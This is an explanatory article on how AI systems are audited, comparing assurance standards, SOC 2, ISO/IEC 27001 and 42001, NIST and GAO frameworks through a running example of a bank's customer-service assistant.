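# Standards and frameworks for auditing AI systems

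## What an audit is and why it needs criteria

In an audit, someone independent gathers evidence about a thing, compares it with stated criteria, and reports a conclusion to people who will rely on it. The best-known kind is the financial audit, in which an accountant checks a company's financial statements against accounting rules. Auditors have also checked information technology for decades, looking at things like who can log in to a system and whether the backups work. Audits of artificial intelligence (AI) are newer. The published standards cover only part of what readers want to know about an AI system, so AI auditors often have to invent their own criteria, which accountants rarely have to do. The choice of criteria therefore strongly affects what the result of an AI audit means.

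### The parts of an audit

Most of the vocabulary comes from accountancy. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes standards for accountants worldwide. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) is its general standard for examining a sustainability report, a company's compliance with a law, or anything else that isn't past financial information.

Suppose a bank puts an AI assistant on its website to answer questions about cards, fees and payments. It runs on a language model the bank rents from an AI developer. When a customer reports a payment they did not make, the assistant should pass the conversation to a human agent. The bank hires an outside firm to check whether this handoff works as well for customers who write in Spanish as for those who write in English.

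| Part | What it is | In the bank's case |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible party | Whoever answers for the thing audited | The bank, which set up the assistant and put it into service |
| Subject matter | The thing measured | How the assistant handled reports of unauthorised payments from January to June |
| Criteria | The benchmarks for judging it | The hand-over rate the assistant has to reach in each language |
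| Evidence | The information behind the auditor's conclusion | Conversation logs, test conversations, interviews with staff |
| Auditor ("practitioner" in ISAE 3000) | Whoever does the examining | The outside firm |
| Intended users | The people the auditor expects to read the report | The bank's board and its supervisor |

Either the bank or the auditor can do the measuring. If the bank counts the hand-overs and states that the assistant met the criteria, the auditor checks whether that statement contains a material misstatement, meaning an error or omission large enough to matter to the readers. The IAASB calls this an attestation engagement. If the auditor does the counting, it is a direct engagement.

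An auditor can test an AI system directly or check the client's own tests. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), most of whom work at an audit firm, compare the two and prefer checking. Direct testing protects better against rubber-stamping, but checking is more efficient at scale. They argue that checking also keeps the auditor at a critical distance, because auditors who run the tests themselves end up judging their own work. This argument holds only to the extent that the auditor can see how the client produced its results.

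Before accepting the job, the firm must check that several preconditions are met. ISAE 3000 requires a subject matter that people can identify and measure consistently, suitable criteria that the readers can see, obtainable evidence, a written report and a rational purpose. If one is missing and the bank cannot supply it, the firm must not accept the work as an assurance engagement unless the law requires it to. In that case, its report must not mention ISAE 3000.

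### Four things that people call "standards"

A sentence such as "the assistant was audited to a recognised standard" can mean at least four things.

Criteria are the benchmarks, here the required hand-over rate, while an auditing standard is a set of rules for the auditor. Two examples of auditing standards are ISAE 3000 and the US Government Accountability Office's *Government Auditing Standards* (2024), known as the "Yellow Book", which sets requirements for audit reports, auditors' qualifications and quality control. Neither standard specifies how many missed fraud reports are too many.

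A control is a human or automated measure that keeps a risk within acceptable limits, such as a software rule that forces a hand-over whenever a customer mentions a stolen card. A control framework organises the objectives for controls, and each organisation then designs its own controls to meet them. COBIT is a well-known control framework for IT.

ISO/IEC 42001 is the management system standard for AI. It covers how an organisation runs its policies, risk assessments and reviews, but doesn't set a level of performance that the product must meet. A bank could therefore comply fully while its AI assistant missed one fraud report in five.

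The categories overlap in use. An auditor can take a management system standard as the criteria and check whether the bank manages its AI as the standard prescribes. That is a legitimate question, but a reader who wants to know about the missed fraud reports will not find the answer in that audit.

### Attestation, certification and accreditation

In everyday professional use, attestation means that an independent practitioner reports a conclusion on whether something meets stated criteria. The IAASB's term is narrower because it excludes engagements in which the practitioner does the measuring, which US attestation standards include. The SOC 2 report, which many technology companies give their customers, is an attestation on a service provider's controls.

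Certification is a body's formal statement that an organisation or product meets a standard. Accreditation is an official body's recognition that a certification body is competent and impartial. If a certifier awards the bank a certificate for its AI management system, the certifier's accreditation is a reason to trust the certificate, but it adds no information about the assistant. Some writers also use "accreditation" for individuals, as when Lam and colleagues ask that AI auditors be "trained and accredited in a standardized manner".

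### How much confidence the conclusion carries

Auditors work to one of two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and gives a positive opinion that the statement being audited is right in all material respects. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk, and concludes only that nothing came to the auditor's attention to suggest that the statement is materially wrong. In the US, an examination gives reasonable assurance and a review gives limited assurance (Journal of Accountancy, *Proposed new sustainability information AT-C sections*, 2026).

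At the bank, an auditor seeking reasonable assurance might test whether the logging software records every conversation, then reread a large sample of logs to check whether staff had labelled them correctly. For limited assurance, the auditor might ask the staff how they counted and look through the monthly figures for unusual jumps.

According to the IAASB, auditors cannot ordinarily quantify the level of assurance. Limited assurance must raise readers' confidence by a clearly more than inconsequential amount, and it can fall anywhere between that minimum and just below reasonable assurance. Readers therefore learn very little from the label alone, so the report has to summarise what the auditor did. Even reasonable assurance falls short of certainty, because auditors test samples, controls have inherent limits, and most evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive.

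A third kind of engagement, called agreed-upon procedures, provides no assurance. The client and the practitioner agree on a list of checks, and the practitioner reports the findings without a conclusion. For example, the practitioner might report, "We sent the assistant 200 test messages and it handed over 187," and leave readers to decide whether 187 is good enough.

### What makes criteria suitable

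Under ISAE 3000, criteria have to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. The properties sound bland in the abstract. They become demanding when applied to an actual criterion, and "the model is fair" is a good one to start with because so many AI policies contain something like it. Here is a possible replacement for the bank:

> When customers reported an unauthorised payment from 1 January to 30 June, the assistant transferred at least 90% of them to a human agent within two replies. This held in both English and Spanish, and the two rates differed by no more than 3 percentage points.

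*Relevant* criteria produce information that helps the intended users make a decision. The board has to decide whether to keep the assistant in service for Spanish speakers, and the hand-over rates bear directly on that decision. A finding that "the model is fair" does not help, partly because it is about the model and not the assistant built on it.

Criteria are *complete* when they include every factor that could reasonably be expected to change the readers' decisions. "Fair" names no factors. The replacement needs both halves because an assistant that ignored 60% of fraud reports in each language would pass the 3-point limit alone. Even with both, the replacement may be incomplete. If older customers often give up before the second reply, the bank needs another criterion to catch that.

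Reliable criteria should give reasonably consistent results when different auditors use them in similar circumstances. One auditor could take "fair" to mean equal error rates across groups and another equal outcomes, and the same system can pass one test and fail the other. The replacement is much better but needs an annex that defines an "unauthorised payment" report and fixes the sample size. If the true rate is about 95% in both languages and auditors sample 400 conversations in each, the 95% margin of error on the measured gap is about 3 points either way. That is as large as the allowed gap, so two competent auditors could reach opposite verdicts by chance. With 4,000 conversations in each language, the margin falls to about 1 point.

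*Neutral* criteria produce information free from bias. If the bank can define "fair" after seeing the results, it can pick whichever definition it passes. The replacement criterion can be biased in the same way if the bank chose the period or the languages because it already knew the figures looked good. Fixing these choices beforehand removes most of the problem.

*Understandable* criteria must produce a result that the intended users can understand. "Fair" fails this test because readers interpret it differently, even though the word is familiar. By contrast, a board member can read the two hand-over rates and know what happened.

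The IAASB does not accept vague descriptions of expectations as criteria, and neither do US rules, though they list slightly different qualities. The PCAOB's *AT Section 101*, an attestation standard kept by the regulator of US public-company auditors, requires objectivity, measurability, completeness and relevance. Objectivity corresponds to the IAASB's neutrality, and measurability to its reliability. The section does not list understandability separately, but if outsiders would probably misread the criteria, the auditor must restrict the report to parties who know them. An auditor should refuse the work when the criteria are too subjective or vague for reasonably consistent measurement. Under both sets of rules, choosing a lower level of assurance does not make such criteria acceptable.

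The resemblance exists because the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) built the core of its current attestation standards on ISAE 3000, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Clarified attestation standards issued* (2016). The AICPA proposed revisions in early 2026. If adopted, they would generally take effect in June 2029 at the earliest, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes* (2026).

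These rules allow the bank to write its own criteria. When a law prescribes criteria, or a recognised expert body issues them after a transparent process, auditors may ordinarily presume that they are suitable. Auditors must assess criteria from any other source, including the client, on their merits. The IAASB adds that purpose-built criteria are unsuitable if they would mislead the intended users. It also considers it desirable for those users or the client to acknowledge that the criteria fit the users' purposes.

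Readers must also be able to see the criteria, whether they are publicly available or set out in the bank's own statement or the audit report. If only certain parties have access to them, the PCAOB requires the auditor to restrict the report to those parties.

Different criteria can be suitable for auditing the same subject. Both the IAASB and the PCAOB use the example of customer satisfaction, which one company might measure by complaints resolved and another by repeat purchases within three months. Both measures can be suitable, but the same company could do well on one and badly on the other. Similarly, two banks could receive clean reports on the "fairness" of their assistants under different suitable criteria, and a reader could not tell from the conclusions which assistant treats customers more evenly.

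### Internal and external audit

Auditors are only some of the people inside an organisation who check its work. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international association, sorts these people using its Three Lines Model, which it reissued in July 2026 in its *Statements of Position* (2026), mainly for boards. The accounting firm CRI summarises it in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*. The first line is management, which owns the risks and handles them day to day. At the bank, this is the team that runs the assistant. The second line is specialists, such as compliance or model-risk staff, who advise, monitor and challenge that team. The third line is internal audit, which gives independent assurance without taking over management's responsibilities. The outside firm belongs to none of the three lines, but the IIA's *The Case for Integrated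 Assurance* (2026) notes that the head of internal audit must coordinate with external providers and consider relying on their work.

"Independent" can mean independent of the managers being audited or independent of the bank itself. Internal auditors are independent only in the first sense, because they still work for the bank. That may be enough for the board, but it usually is not enough for a supervisor or a customer. Lam and colleagues even class internal audits as self-assessment, along with work by outside contractors who lack robust safeguards against conflicts of interest. In their view, an external auditor can still be independent when paid by the bank. Companies pay their financial auditors too, and possible safeguards include bans on selling other services to the same client and legal liability for false assurance.

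Other duties within the organization can also weaken an auditor's independence. A head of internal audit who takes on second-line work, such as helping to set the hand-over target, may later have to audit against that target. The IIA permits this dual role only with safeguards.

### Evaluations, red-teaming and impact assessments

In AI, people also use the word "audit" for many other activities. For *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) searched six databases in November 2024 and reviewed 58 documents on audits of how an AI system's parts work together. Nearly two-thirds proposed or conceptualised an approach instead of applying an existing one, and the reviewers found large gaps between the practices described and what people traditionally expect of an audit.

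A model evaluation measures how a model performs on a set of tasks and usually produces a score. The score can serve as evidence in an audit once a criterion states what score is good enough. In a red-team exercise, people attack a system to find ways to make it fail. If they trick a bank's assistant into revealing another customer's balance, they have proved that this can happen, but not how often it does. A red team that finds nothing may not have tried the right attack. An impact assessment identifies whom a system might affect and how. Lam and colleagues distinguish it from an audit because it produces an open-ended list of risks or impacts, whereas an audit has to end in a determination such as pass or fail.

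Model evaluations are also limited as audit evidence because they don't test the whole system. Davis and colleagues write that aerospace auditors test at the same level as the requirement, so a requirement on the whole aircraft needs tests of the whole aircraft. For AI, they cite a 2025 count in which more than 57% of measures for responsible AI targeted the model and only 3% targeted the full system. The developer's benchmark scores for the bank's rented model don't cover the bank's routing software or the number of people on its fraud desk at two in the morning, and both affect how many customers reach a human.

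## How established IT audits work

Auditors of ordinary IT systems rarely have to write criteria from scratch. The bank with the AI assistant could encounter four established kinds of IT audit in a single year. Its internal auditors may use COBIT to review how the bank manages its technology. The company that stores the assistant's conversation logs may send the bank a SOC 2 report, and perhaps a certificate under ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for information security. The accountants who audit the bank's financial statements will test its general IT controls, the basic controls over software changes, access and operations that its accounting systems depend on.

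| | Who issues it | What it contains | What the reader gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| COBIT 2019 | ISACA, an association of IT auditors and related professions | 40 objectives in five domains | No set report; often an internal audit report |
| Trust Services Criteria | AICPA | 61 criteria in five categories | A SOC 2 report with an accountant's opinion |
| ISO/IEC 27001:2022 | Two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC | Seven clauses of requirements and a list of 93 controls | A certificate valid for three years |
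| General IT controls | Nobody issues an official list; in the US, the PCAOB sets the rules for testing them | Three areas: software changes, access and computer operations | Part of the opinion on a company's financial controls |

### COBIT

ISACA has developed COBIT for 30 years. In the 2019 edition, 5 of the 40 objectives concern the board's work. The other 35 concern management: 14 on planning, 11 on building and buying systems, 6 on running them and 4 on monitoring. The compliance publisher First Reference counts 231 practices and 1,202 activities under the objectives.

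For the objective "Managed IT Changes", for example, ISACA supplies a purpose, example metrics and a list of activities, each with a capability level, and suggests which roles should be responsible and accountable. The bank still has to decide who signs off on which changes. It does not have to adopt all 40 objectives, and CIO Index's *What Is COBIT?* warns against treating COBIT as a checklist of controls. An auditor who uses COBIT therefore has to agree with the bank on which objectives apply and how well the bank should meet them.

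COBIT 2019 was still the current edition in late July 2026. ISACA has since launched COBIT 7, with a revised assessment model.

### A SOC 2 examination from scope to opinion

A hosting company with 500 customers can't let 500 sets of auditors into its data centre. Instead, it hires one accounting firm to examine its controls and gives the report to any customer who asks.

The company starts by choosing which system the examination covers and which categories of criteria apply. The AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020) defines the five categories named in its title. Processing integrity means the system processes data completely, accurately and on time. The 33 "common criteria" apply to every category, and security has no others. Availability adds 3 criteria, processing integrity 5, confidentiality 2 and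 privacy 18. Security, confidentiality and privacy would be the sensible categories for the bank's conversation logs, but the hosting company decides, and many companies choose only security.

It also chooses between two types of report. In a type 1 report, the auditor gives an opinion on the design of the controls at one date. A type 2 report covers a period, often six or twelve months. It adds an opinion on whether the controls worked throughout that period and lists the auditor's tests and their results. The bank should ask for type 2, because a type 1 report contains no evidence that anyone followed the controls.

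Next, the company's management writes a description of the system, its promises to customers and its controls. It also signs a statement that the description is fair and the controls meet the criteria. The AICPA has separate criteria for this description and proposed an update to them in November (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*).

The accounting firm checks that it is independent and assesses where the system could fail. It then examines the design of the controls and tests how they operated. Only a licensed certified public accountant (CPA) may sign the report. In the Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, AICPA vice president Amy Pawlicki explains that a SOC 2 report gives the same level of assurance as a financial audit and is not a certification. Firms cannot offer a cheaper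 version with limited assurance, because the AICPA does not let practitioners perform a review of internal control.

The finished type 2 report contains the auditor's opinion, management's statement, the description, and the tests with their results. The opinion is unqualified if everything is right in all material respects. If the auditor finds a material problem confined to part of the subject matter, the opinion is qualified, meaning it holds "except for" that problem. If the problems are worse, the auditor gives an adverse opinion. An auditor who doesn't have enough evidence gives no opinion. The company may share the report only with people who know enough about the system to understand it. A shorter version for the general public, SOC 3, leaves out the detailed tests.

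A clean opinion also depends on controls that customers must carry out themselves. The hosting company may assume that the bank tells it when an employee with access to the logs leaves. Mondaq's *The Evolution of SOC Reporting*, which draws on a 2024 benchmark study, puts the average at about nine such controls per SOC 2 report. If the bank never reads the report's list of these controls, a former employee could still open the logs even though the hosting company did everything it promised.

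### Following one control through the audit

Suppose the hosting company has a rule that a second developer must approve every software change before it goes live. A bad change could expose the bank's logs to another customer. The relevant criterion, CC8.1, requires the company to authorise, test and approve its changes, among other things, but does not prescribe this rule.

The auditor first checks the design by asking whether the rule would meet the criterion if everyone followed it. The PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the US standard for auditing a public company's controls over financial reporting, distinguishes deficiencies in design from deficiencies in operation, and SOC 2 auditors do the same. If the company's software lets developers approve their own changes under a second account, the design is deficient however careful the staff are. Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria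 for SOC 2 Reports* stresses keeping the duties of developing and approving changes separate. The auditor then typically follows one change from request to release to see how the rule works in practice.

The auditor then checks whether staff followed the rule. Suppose they released 900 changes between January and June. The auditor needs a complete list of those changes. A list from the approval system would omit any that bypassed it, so a careful auditor uses the servers' records of what staff installed.

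The auditor picks 25 of the 900 changes at random and compares the time of approval with the time of release. If all 25 pass, the auditor can be about 90% confident that fewer than 9% of the changes went out without approval, which could still mean almost 80 unapproved changes. To lower the limit to 5% at the same confidence, the auditor would have to test about 45 changes and find no failures. The AICPA's criteria don't specify a sample size, so the auditor has to decide how much uncertainty is acceptable.

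Now suppose one of the 25 fails. An engineer released a fix at three in the morning during an outage, and a colleague approved it after breakfast. If the company has an emergency procedure that allows late approval, the auditor checks the change against that procedure and may find nothing wrong. If it has none, this is an exception, and it goes into the report:

| Criterion | Control | Test | Result |
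|---|---|---|---|
| CC8.1 | A second developer approves each change before release | Compared approval and release times for 25 of 900 changes | Exception: staff released 1 of the 25 before approval |

The auditor has to find out whether the exception was a one-off, which may mean testing more changes, and whether another control would have caught a bad change. If a manager reviews all releases every morning, for example, the company may still meet the criterion and get an unqualified opinion. If 8 of the 25 changes had failed the test and no other control would have caught a bad one, the auditor would probably qualify the opinion. A customer who reads only an unqualified opinion would miss the three-in-the-morning release, so the table of tests is often the most useful part of the report.

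In financial audits, the PCAOB requires auditors to test a control directly and does not let them infer that it works from the absence of errors. By the same reasoning, the company cannot show that its control works by pointing out that none of the unapproved changes did any damage, since it may have been lucky.

### Why one test can be enough for an automated control

The hosting company could replace its rule with release software that blocks every change lacking a second approval. The auditor would then submit one approved change and one unapproved change and see what happens. Such software is deterministic, meaning that the same input under the same settings always gives the same result. Testing 25 ordinary changes would add almost nothing. (A language model can answer the same message differently on two occasions, so this shortcut does not carry over to it.)

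A test of an automated control stays valid only as long as nobody alters or bypasses the software. General IT controls are meant to prevent both. In a financial audit, the PCAOB allows the auditor to rely on an earlier year's test of a fully automated control under two conditions. First, the general controls over program changes, access to programs and computer operations must be effective, and the auditor must keep testing them. Second, the auditor must verify that the automated control hasn't changed since it was last tested. The PCAOB calls this approach "benchmarking".

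The second condition covers more than the program's code. One of the PCAOB's examples is a program that calculates interest income from a table of rates. If someone enters a wrong rate, the program will consistently calculate the wrong interest. In another example, a control designed for a file of positive amounts stops working once staff start posting credits as negative amounts. Benchmarking works best for stable software, especially purchased software whose source code the customer cannot change.

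The auditor eventually has to retest the automated control, but the PCAOB sets no interval. The consultancy Protiviti (2022) says three years is generally appropriate and that high-risk areas such as revenue are typically ineligible for benchmarking.

Weak general controls can therefore undermine dozens of automated controls at once. If these weaknesses create a reasonable possibility of a material error in the accounts, the company has what the PCAOB calls a material weakness, and the auditor must give an adverse opinion on its internal control. Amendments to the PCAOB's evidence rules put more emphasis on IT controls for fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025.

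### ISO/IEC 27001 and the statement of applicability

ISO/IEC 27001 is a management system standard, so it mostly concerns how a company runs its information security. Seven clauses set out the mandatory requirements, which cover areas such as leadership, risk assessment, internal audit and improvement. An annex lists 93 controls: 37 organisational, 8 on people, 14 physical and 34 technological.

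The company must meet the requirements of all seven clauses, but it does not have to use all 93 controls. It assesses its own risks, decides which controls it needs, and checks its choice against the annex in case it has overlooked anything. It records the result in a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls, the reasons for them and whether they are in place. The company must also justify leaving out any control in the annex. For example, a company that writes no software could reasonably exclude the control on secure coding.

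Certification has its own rules, mainly in ISO/IEC 17021-1 and ISO/IEC 27006-1. In stage 1, the certification body's auditors read the company's documents and decide whether the company is ready for stage 2. In stage 2, they check whether staff do what the documents prescribe. The company must correct any major nonconformity before it gets the certificate. The auditors then return at least once a year, and the company needs a full recertification before its three-year certificate expires.

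The hosting company's customers normally see only the certificate, which states the scope and identifies the version of the statement of applicability. A certificate that covers "the head office in Leeds" is of little use to the bank if the conversation logs are in a data centre in Dublin. The bank should ask for the statement too. Even with both documents, it would not see the results of individual tests, which a type 2 SOC 2 report includes.

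### What the company still decides

SOC 2 leaves at least as much to the company, because the AICPA sets the criteria but not the controls. Below each criterion, the AICPA lists "points of focus", suggestions about what to consider. A company's controls need not address every point, as long as they materially meet the criterion, according to Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus*. The AICPA revised the points of focus in 2022 without changing the criteria, as Colby (2023) explains in *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports*. It has since proposed changing the criteria too and will take comments until 15 January 2027, according to O'Bannon (2026) in *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*.

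The company also largely chooses the level of performance it is audited against. Many of the criteria end with the phrase "to meet the entity's objectives", and in SOC 2 those objectives come largely from the company's own promises to customers. The AICPA states that the availability category sets no minimum level of performance. One hosting company might promise 95% uptime, which allows 18 days of outage a year, while a competitor promises 99.99%, which allows 53 minutes. Both can get an unqualified opinion on availability.

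Even the established IT audits don't give customers a common pass mark, but they let the bank find out what it is relying on. Management has to disclose its main promises in the system description, and the auditor checks that description, so the bank can see whether it is dealing with the 18-day company or the 53-minute one.

### What mature audit regimes have in common

SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001 certification and US financial audits share four features, despite all these choices.

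In established IT audits, an organization separate from the company under audit sets the standards. The AICPA publishes drafts of its criteria for comment, ISO and IEC put their drafts to a vote of national standards bodies, and the PCAOB needs the SEC's approval for its standards.

Auditors need recognised qualifications. US state laws allow only licensed CPAs to issue SOC 2 reports, and certification bodies must show that their auditors are competent in information security. ISACA offers a qualification for IT auditors called CISA, and CISA holders must follow ISACA's audit standards. ISACA's *ITAF Updates Reflect Evolving Emerging Technology Landscape* presents the fifth edition of these standards.

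Outside bodies or reviewers also check an audit firm's work. The PCAOB inspects the auditors of public companies, and the Journal of Accountancy reports that its 2025 inspections found far fewer audits with insufficient evidence than its 2024 inspections did. Most other work by US accountants is subject to peer review, in which an independent reviewer examines a sample of a firm's engagements under a programme that the AICPA oversees. Accreditation bodies check certifiers in a similar way, partly by watching them at work.

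Finally, the report has a fixed form, so a reader who has seen one SOC 2 report knows where to find the opinion, the scope and the exceptions in the next one.

An internal review against COBIT has fewer of these protections. ISACA issues the framework, and its CISA rules may bind the auditor, but the bank chooses the objectives and often the form of the report.

### The quality problems of 2026

In February 2026, the chair and several members of the AICPA's SOC 2 Working Group warned in the Journal of Accountancy that these safeguards were under strain (*Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*). Dozens of software vendors now sell tools that collect evidence for SOC 2 examinations. The tools are useful because they let an auditor pull records straight from a client's systems instead of asking for screenshots. The problem is vendors that promise "compliance" within weeks or even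 hours and then refer the client to an accounting firm in their network. Some of the marketing alludes to thousands of reports a year.

Terry O'Brien, a working group member, said of such firms' reports that "they're all exactly the same, with a different client logo on it". In April, Pawlicki described a worse practice, in which some vendors allegedly promise clean opinions and draft the reports themselves, and a CPA who did none of the work signs them.

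It is hard to tell how common these problems are, because neither the working group's members nor Pawlicki gave a figure. Pawlicki thinks most service organisations and accounting firms do the work properly. Several of the critics work for firms that compete with the high-volume providers, so they have a commercial reason to complain. The vendors reply that they have made SOC 2 cheaper and more accessible, which is probably also true. The concern is not new. Maner Costerisan's *Completing Peer Review Engagement Profiles* refers to an alert from December 2022 and to the risk that auditors trust information from SOC 2 tools without testing whether the tools work.

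Business arrangements can also threaten the auditor's independence. The Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* (2026) lists contract terms to watch for. A vendor might sell the software and the examination as one package and set the auditor's fee, impose a fixed deadline, or charge the auditor for access to evidence. An auditor who gets most new clients from one vendor has a strong incentive to avoid giving that vendor's customers a qualified opinion. Under the AICPA's code of conduct, auditors who cannot reduce such threats to an acceptable level must decline the work.

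The AICPA's Peer Review Board responded in May 2026 with an alert to reviewers, described in the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. The board said that looking at a single SOC 2 file is often not enough. A copied report can look adequate until someone compares it with the original. Where timelines look unreasonable or there are other warning signs, reviewers may now select several engagements, often about five, from different partners and compare the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. If these are identical because the firm did not tailor its work to each client, the reviewer should classify the engagements as "nonconforming", which can lead to a deficiency in the firm's own review report. The AICPA also planned to contact the leaders of upcoming reviews directly from 1 June.

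Peer review can catch a licensed firm that skimps on its audits, but only if the firm has enrolled. It does not cover people who sign reports without a licence. Pawlicki says they are breaking state law, but state authorities are responsible for enforcing the law.

Customers can do some of the checking themselves. The bank can look up whether the firm that signed its supplier's report has a licence and a recent peer review. It can also read the report's description of the auditor's tests. If the auditor mostly asked staff whether they followed the rules, and seldom looked at records of what they did, the bank has little reason to rely on the opinion. Another bad sign is a report with nothing specific to storing a bank's conversation logs.

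## Which published AI standards an auditor can use

Before the bank writes its own target for handing over fraud reports, it should check whether a recognised body has already published one. Standards bodies, auditors' associations, US government agencies and at least one insurance start-up have all issued documents on AI that people call standards. As of December 2026, none of the main ones gives a hand-over rate that the bank could adopt for its Spanish-speaking customers, but some would still save it a lot of work.

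An auditor first needs to know whether a document contains requirements or advice, because somebody has to turn advice into criteria before anyone can audit against it. The auditor should also find out whether the document sets a measurable pass mark, who may do the audit, and who checks the auditor's work.

| Document and issuer | What it covers | Requirements or advice? | Measurable pass mark? | Who may audit | Who checks the auditor |
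|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 (ISO and IEC) | How an organisation manages AI | Requirements | No, the organisation sets its own | Anyone, but an accredited certificate needs an accredited certifier | National accreditation bodies |
| ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO and IEC) | Bodies that certify against ISO/IEC 42001 | Requirements | None for AI systems | National accreditation bodies | Other accreditation bodies |
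| AI Risk Management Framework (NIST, a US government agency) | How an organisation manages AI risk | Advice | No | Anyone | Nobody in particular |
| AI Auditing Framework (IIA) | AI governance and management | Advice | No | Internal auditors | An outside assessor, every five years |
| AI audit toolkit (ISACA) | Controls over AI | Advice | No | Anyone | ISACA, for holders of its qualifications |
| AI guidance (COSO, a group of accounting and audit bodies) | Risk management and internal control | Advice | No | Internal or external auditors | Depends on the auditor's profession |
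| AI Accountability Framework (GAO) | Government bodies and their AI systems | Advice, with audit procedures | No, the organisation picks the metrics | Government auditors and outside assessors | Peer reviewers, if the auditor follows the Yellow Book |
| AIUC-1 (AIUC, an insurance start-up) | An AI agent and the company behind it | Requirements | Includes technical tests, but apparently no common failure rate | AIUC tests; firms it approves audit | AIUC |
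| AI Controls Matrix (Cloud Security Alliance) | AI services and their suppliers | Control objectives | No | The supplier itself, or an outside auditor | Nobody, for a self-assessment |
| CertifAIEd (IEEE, an engineers' association) | The ethics of an AI system | Requirements | No common performance level | Assessors whom IEEE authorises | IEEE |
| ForHumanity schemes (ForHumanity, a non-profit) | AI systems and their owners | Requirements | Yes-or-no criteria, which seldom fix a performance level | Auditors whom ForHumanity certifies | ForHumanity |
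| European standards for the AI Act (CEN and CENELEC) | High-risk AI systems and their providers | Requirements, in preparation | Probably few, because they span many industries | The provider, or an outside body where the Act demands one | National authorities, for the outside bodies |

### ISO/IEC 42001: the organisation sets the limit

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It is open to any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI, so both the bank and the developer of its rented model could seek a certificate.

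The layout closely follows that of ISO/IEC 27001, with seven clauses of requirements, a statement of applicability and an annex, which here lists 38 controls. The main addition is an impact assessment, in which the organisation works out how an AI system could affect individuals, groups and society.

Clause 6.1.1 matters most to anyone looking for a pass mark. It requires the organisation to "establish and maintain AI risk criteria" that help it tell acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. ISO does not supply those criteria.

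Suppose the bank decides that its assistant may miss one fraud report in ten, and a competitor settles on three in ten. Each writes down its limit, gets management's approval, tests its assistant every month and acts when the result is worse than the limit. Both can earn the certificate, and a customer comparing the two certificates will not see that the limits differ.

The certifier can still object when the competitor's documents contradict each other. If the impact assessment describes customers losing their savings because nobody blocked a card, but the risk assessment rates that harm as minor, the auditor can raise a nonconformity. An auditor has a much weaker basis for objecting to a limit that is merely lenient. The controls in the annex have the same weakness. One requires the organisation to define how it will verify and validate an AI system and what criteria it will use, and the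 auditor checks that these criteria exist and that staff applied them.

According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*, the certification audit has two stages, like the one for ISO/IEC 27001. In the second, auditors check whether the management system works in practice by looking at whether people held the reviews and followed up on the results. They may use the assistant's test results as evidence, but they do not certify the assistant.

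### Who checks the certifiers

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets the rules for bodies that certify against ISO/IEC 42001. It supplements the general rules for certifiers in ISO/IEC 17021-1 with, for example, rules on what an audit team must know about AI and how a certifier calculates the time an audit needs. The team's knowledge and the time available both affect what the auditors can find. An auditor with a background in information security can check a list of access rights but may not notice that the developers tested a model on the same data they trained it on. Even an expert may miss this with only two days on site.

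Few other AI schemes have as much outside supervision as ISO/IEC 42001 certification. National accreditation bodies check the certifiers and evaluate one another under international agreements. For example, ANAB in the United States, RvA in the Netherlands and UKAS in the United Kingdom have each accredited the British certifier BSI for ISO/IEC 42001.

A certifier can sell ISO/IEC 42001 certificates without being accredited. A bank that receives an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from a supplier should check that it carries an accreditation body's mark and that the accreditation covers this standard, since the certifier may be accredited only for ISO/IEC 27001.

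### The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 as voluntary advice. The framework has four functions, Govern, Map, Measure and Manage, and lists 72 outcomes under them for an organisation to aim for. One is that the organisation has evaluated fairness and bias and documented the results. A bank that ran a single weak test and filed the results could plausibly argue that it had achieved this outcome.

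NIST deliberately set no pass mark. Its framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", and one of the 72 outcomes is that the organisation has determined and documented its own tolerance. This is reasonable for a document that covers every industry, because an error rate that nobody would notice in film recommendations could be disastrous in fraud detection.

NIST has also issued narrower guidance. Its July 2024 profile on generative AI describes 12 risks, such as confidently stated falsehoods, and suggests actions for each. A 2025 draft profile covers the overlap between AI and cybersecurity.

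The cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser notes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the NIST framework has no direct certification path. If a supplier advertises itself as "NIST certified" for AI, the bank should ask who issued the certificate and against which criteria. An accounting firm could examine whether a supplier's practices match selected outcomes in the framework. The firm and the supplier would first have to agree on what evidence is enough for each outcome, which would mean writing most of the criteria themselves.

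### Guidance from the auditing world

Several auditing bodies have published guidance that can help an auditor decide what to examine. The GAO's is the most practical, although it dates from June 2021 and is meant mainly for federal agencies. It groups 31 practices under governance, data, performance and monitoring, with questions for auditors to ask and procedures to carry out.

The performance practices call for metrics for both the components of an AI system and the system as a whole. If the bank offers only the benchmark scores of the rented model, an auditor could use these practices to ask for figures on the complete assistant, including the hand-over to the fraud desk. The GAO wants the metrics to be precise, consistent and reproducible, which is close to what accountants mean by reliable criteria. It lets the organisation choose the metrics and set the required level of performance.

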